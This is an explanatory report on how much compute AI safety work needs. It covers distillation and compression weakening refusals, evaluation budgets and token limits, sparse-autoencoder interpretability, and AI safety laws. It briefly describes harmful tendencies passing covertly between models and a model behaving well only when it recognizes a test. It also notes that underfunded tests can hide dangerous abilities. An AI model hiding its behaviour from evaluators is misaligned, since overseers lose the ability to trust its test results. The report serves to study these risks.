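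In distillation, a small model learns whatever the larger model's outputs teach. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested models that DeepSeek had made by training existing open-weight models on the outputs of its R1 model. The resulting models were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. The new training had improved their reasoning but apparently weakened their refusals. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, made two such models safer by training them on examples of safe reasoning, while preserving their scores on six reasoning benchmarks.

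Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies also passed between models, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base model. A developer that distills its own large model into a small one faces more risk, since the two may well be related, and checking the training text wouldn't be enough to catch the problem.

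All of these experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

Frontier developers use at least some of these methods. OpenAI did the final training of gpt-oss-120b with most of its parameters already stored in about four bits each, so its safety training and tests applied to the compressed model. DeepSeek similarly rounded numbers during the last stage of training V4.1-Flash. Compressing a model during training avoids much of the risk of compressing it after safety training. Google used distillation for the smaller Gemini 2.5 models, according to its 2025 report on the series. Pruning appears less often in published designs. American developers disclose too little about their largest models for outsiders to tell which methods they use.

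### Models on phones and laptops

Compression can make a model small enough to run on a user's own device. A model with 3 billion parameters takes 6 GB at 16 bits each, which is too much for many phones, but only 0.75 GB at 2 bits. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model of about this size that Apple trained to work with 2-bit parameters.

Requests to such a model don't have to leave the device. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that safeguards on the developer's servers can't check the requests. Any runtime safeguard has to run on the device too, where it shares memory and battery with the model. A second language model would use a lot of both on a phone, but a probe like Anthropic's would add almost no computation.

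Whoever controls the software decides whether the safeguard stays in place. A phone maker can build it into the operating system and update it later. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop can leave it out, and may also be using a version that a volunteer compressed and the original developer never tested. For these users, the refusals trained into the model may be the only protection left, so it matters more that compression preserves them.

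The danger is limited for now because a model small enough for a phone can do much less than a frontier model. The danger will grow if small models keep improving, and a power shortage could add to it. Running a request on a phone uses the owner's electricity instead of the developer's, so a developer that can't get a larger grid connection has a reason to move simple requests onto its customers' devices.

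## What testing and interpretability cost, and what protects them

A developer that compresses a model or shortens its reasoning has to test whether the model is still safe. It may also want to study the model's internals to learn why it behaves that way. One round of tests costs very little compared with training a frontier model, though the hardest tests are quickly getting more expensive. Interpretability tools that cover a whole model can cost far more, and no major AI law requires anyone to build them.

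### What a round of tests costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as agents on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. Testing one model cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive, which tests web browsing. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark because it would have cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the project.

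The cost of testing one model on a set of tasks is:

$$\text{cost} = N \times r \times T \times p$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *r* the number of attempts per task, *T* the number of tokens per attempt and *p* the price per token.

The UK's AISI has a set of 71 hacking tasks that makes a useful example. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report that each model got five attempts at each task and could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives costs for runs with the same limit on some of the institute's tasks. They averaged about $10 and never reached $60. If the most expensive run used all its tokens, the price was at most $1.20 per million. If every attempt used the full allowance at that price, the whole set would cost:

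$$71 \times 5 \times 50 \times \$1.20 = \$21{,}300$$

At the $10 average, it would cost $3,550. With a more expensive model such as Opus 4.1, for which Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens in 2025, it would cost about $266,000 without discounts.

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. At the lower price, the hacking tests would cost 0.007% as much as a $300 million run, and at the higher price, 0.09% as much.

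They also use little energy. The 355 attempts could use up to 17.8 billion tokens in total. At the efficiency estimated earlier for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, that takes less than 1 MWh, which a site with 100 MW of computers uses in about half a minute. Even if a frontier model needed 50 times as much energy per token, the tests would use less energy than the site uses in half an hour. A power shortage therefore gives a developer almost no reason to skip the tests.

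The total rises when a developer runs many sets of tests on many versions of a model. A hundred sets of this size on ten versions would cost about $21 million, or 7% of the $300 million cost of the training run.

Staff time can limit testing more than compute does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need fixing and people have to check whether the model cheated. More electricity wouldn't shorten these delays much. METR says its limited capacity means it may skip some models. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published measurement.

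### Why an underfunded test can miss a danger

Every test has to stop the model at some point, and a model that failed might have succeeded with more tokens. AISI has a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The token limit also changes estimates of a model's time horizon. Here, that means the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. An agent needs thousands of tokens for something a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those probably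 include many of the most dangerous ones.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for some of its published results. Without it, models succeed so often on these tasks that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The low limit is useful for comparing models, but it gives a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could do with a model.

More tokens don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limits on five public benchmarks and averaged the gains across six models.

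| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

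The FrontierMath result is shaky because it comes from only 12 problems. But on AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds on what the models can do. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

Kapoor and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But both results can be right, because the studies tested different things. Kapoor and colleagues changed how much a model reasoned, with a setting of only 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while McFadyen and colleagues let models keep working for longer and submit more than one answer.

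An evaluator can't know in advance where a model will stop improving. Many evaluators report the score once it levels off, but METR (2026) notes that this doesn't work if the score never does. They can instead choose a target score and report the spending needed to reach it. For a dangerous ability, this roughly estimates what an attacker would have to pay. That amount falls as computing gets cheaper, so a model that was too expensive to misuse when its developer tested it could become affordable to misuse a year later.

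Too few attempts can also hide a danger. If a model succeeds in a share *q* of its attempts, the chance that all *r* attempts fail is:

$$(1-q)^r$$

If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who runs five attempts has a 95% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one. The evaluator would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, which would cost $3,000 for a single task at $10 per attempt.

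Evaluators can save some of this money by stopping a test once the result is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes free software that does this. On public benchmarks, the software avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without changing the estimated scores. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so it saves the least when testing for rare dangers, which need the most attempts.

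The hardest tests will probably keep needing more energy. With the lower token limit, AISI estimated that time horizons on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost sixfold growth a year. It found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly with the time a person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. Tests that keep up with the best models would therefore need about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. If the energy per token falls only as fast as chips improve, the tests' energy use would grow about 2.5- to 4-fold a year, somewhat faster than the power demand of the largest training runs.

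A recent model used up to a billion tokens on one of Epoch AI's software tests. At $1.20 per million tokens, an attempt of that length costs $1,200, and five such attempts at each of 71 similar tasks would cost $426,000. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but many universities can't.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Tests show what a model does in particular situations. Interpretability researchers want to know what happens inside it, partly because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test.

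The difficulty is that the activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces, are hard to read. One number can play a part in many concepts, and one concept can be spread over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It translates the activations into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the few that remain:

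$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *f* the list of features and *x̂* the rebuilt version. The *W* and *b* terms are numbers learned in training, and *σ* sets weak features to zero. Training minimizes:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt list, and the second counts the features in use. A larger *λ* forces the autoencoder to use fewer of them.

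If this works, many features correspond to something a person can recognize. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) shows a feature that responds to words about online scams, such as "Nigerian Prince". When researchers switch on a set of features related to pirates, the chatbot answers like a pirate. Safety researchers hope to find features for deception or hidden goals in the same way.

### Gemma Scope's compute and storage

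Google DeepMind released the first large public collection of these tools, Gemma Scope, in 2024. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features. The autoencoders cover every layer of two open-weight Gemma 2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and three layers of a 27-billion-parameter model.

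Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter model (Google DeepMind, 2024). GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. This is similar to the INTELLECT-1 training run over the internet, and 0.06% of a frontier run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

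Denain and Wu convert computation to dollars by assuming that chips run at 15 to 35% of their peak speed and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, Gemma Scope's computing would have cost roughly $70,000 to $340,000. Google used its own chips, so its actual cost may have been quite different.

Storage was a bigger obstacle than you would expect from these figures. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 22.5 million gigabytes). Activations from a single place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes. Saving them still made sense because recreating them by rerunning the model would have cost at least ten times as much as storing them for 10 to 100 days.

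Google DeepMind followed with Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained interpretability tools with more than a trillion parameters in total. It hasn't published the total compute. The largest model studied was no bigger than the largest in the first release, so much of the growth came from covering all of its layers and adding new kinds of tools.

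### How the cost grows with the model

The compute needed for one autoencoder follows from its size. It has about 2*dM* parameters, where *d* is the length of the activation list and *M* the number of features. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each of *n* tokens, so:

$$C \approx 12\,d\,M\,n$$

A full set needs several autoencoders for every layer. Larger models have more layers and longer activation lists, and probably need more features, so the resources required multiply.

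Developers don't publish the dimensions of their frontier models, but suppose one has 100 layers with 16,000 activations each, and researchers train three autoencoders per layer, each with 10 million features, on 8 billion tokens. Training all 300 autoencoders would take 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about 5% of the computation in a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, this would cost roughly $6 million to $26 million. Storing the activations would take about 154 petabytes. Training several versions of each autoencoder, as Google did, would multiply the computing cost.

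Tools that follow a computation through several layers need even more compute. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that without special methods, compute and the number of parameters both grow with the square of the number of layers. They say in the introduction that a more efficient method makes compute grow only in proportion to the number of layers. But they say in an appendix that they didn't find it useful to extend that method to the type of autoencoder they released, so it's unclear how much compute it saved.

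The researchers' choices suggest that computing resources are a real limit. They built tools spanning every layer only for their two smallest models, and connected just four layers in the larger ones. The resources a full tool needs grow with the square of the number of layers. The 1-billion-parameter model has 26 layers and the 27-billion-parameter model has 62, so this factor alone means a full tool for the larger model needs almost six times the resources.

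### What outside researchers can afford

Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, a set of trained autoencoders, partly because the high cost of training such tools was limiting research outside industry. Researchers can download the autoencoders and study a Gemma model without paying for that training. But they depend on Google's choice of models, and none of these is near the frontier.

Researchers need a model's activations to train an autoencoder on it. If a developer sells access only to the model's answers, researchers can't get the activations even if they have the money for the work. They can get them from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, but they still have to pay for the computing.

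Testing is much easier for outsiders because anyone with an account can run many of the tests, but Kapoor and colleagues still reached their budget limit at $20,000. OpenAI gave them credits to use its models, which helped the project but shows how outside evaluators can come to depend on the companies they study. Government institutes such as AISI have more money and can sometimes test models before release.

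A public computing cluster could help. California's AI safety law, SB 53, provides for a consortium to plan one, called CalCompute, but building it depends on state funding. Even with a cluster, researchers would need developers' permission to study the internals of closed models.

### What the law requires

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't specify any tests, but a developer that commits to a test in its framework must either run it or publicly change the framework and explain why.

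New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum fine is about 47 times the $21,300 estimate for AISI's hacking tests, so a developer that skipped a set of tests it had promised would save little compared with the fine it could face. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

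The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, comes closest to protecting compute for safety. Under the code, evaluations should have adequate computing budgets, with enough for long runs and repeats, but it doesn't set an amount.

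| Source of protection | Does it require testing? | Does it require disclosure? | Does it set a minimum of compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only what the developer's framework promises | Yes, including summaries of risk assessments | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly through the developer's framework | Yes, including incidents | No |
| Illinois audit law | It requires outside audits | Yes | No |
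| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Yes, mostly to regulators | No, but the code asks for "adequate" compute |
| Developers' own frameworks | Usually | Varies | Usually not |
| Customers | Sometimes, by contract | Sometimes | Rarely |

These laws apply based on the developer or the market it serves, so a developer can't avoid them by moving a data center. But they mostly cover large companies and don't fund outside evaluators.

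Developers' own frameworks can be stricter than the law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, makes some releases depend on adequate safeguards. A developer can weaken its own policy, although SB 53 now requires it to disclose the change publicly. OpenAI's 20% pledge was the clearest attempt to reserve a share of compute for safety, but no law required the company to keep it.

Customers mostly protect tests that matter to them. A bank may demand evidence that an agent won't leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone else build a weapon.

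### Which work is most exposed

Work that is required and uses little computing power is fairly safe from a power shortage. A developer gains almost nothing by dropping a short test for dangerous abilities, and dropping it could bring a fine or delay a launch. The greater threat to this work is a rushed schedule that leaves evaluators too little time to check the results.

Required work is easier to weaken without breaking any rule when it is expensive. A developer could run every test its framework names but give the model only 2 million tokens per task, or five attempts when it needs 300. The published score would look reassuring, and an auditor who checked only that the test took place would find nothing wrong. Regulators could make this much harder by requiring developers to publish the token limit, the number of attempts and whether the score was still rising when the test ended. McFadyen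 and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. Developers could do this with data they already have.

Safety work that is optional and uses a lot of compute is the most exposed to cuts, and large-scale interpretability is the clearest example. None of the laws above requires it, few customers ask for it, and building a full set of tools for a frontier model could take several percent of the compute used in a training run. The benefits are also uncertain. Lieberum and colleagues call sparse autoencoders an immature technique, and researchers still don't agree on how to measure the autoencoders' quality.

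Companies may still fund interpretability research when no law requires it. Google DeepMind expanded Gemma Scope without any legal duty to do so, but Google designs its own AI chips, and a developer with less compute might not have done the same. Research on activations can also pay for itself, as it did when Anthropic's probes made its misuse classifiers cheaper.

More safety research may also come to need a lot of compute. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment needs methods, tested through many rounds of experiments, that turn more compute into more honest models and better monitoring. If that is right, a developer could pass every required test and still devote far too little compute to safety.
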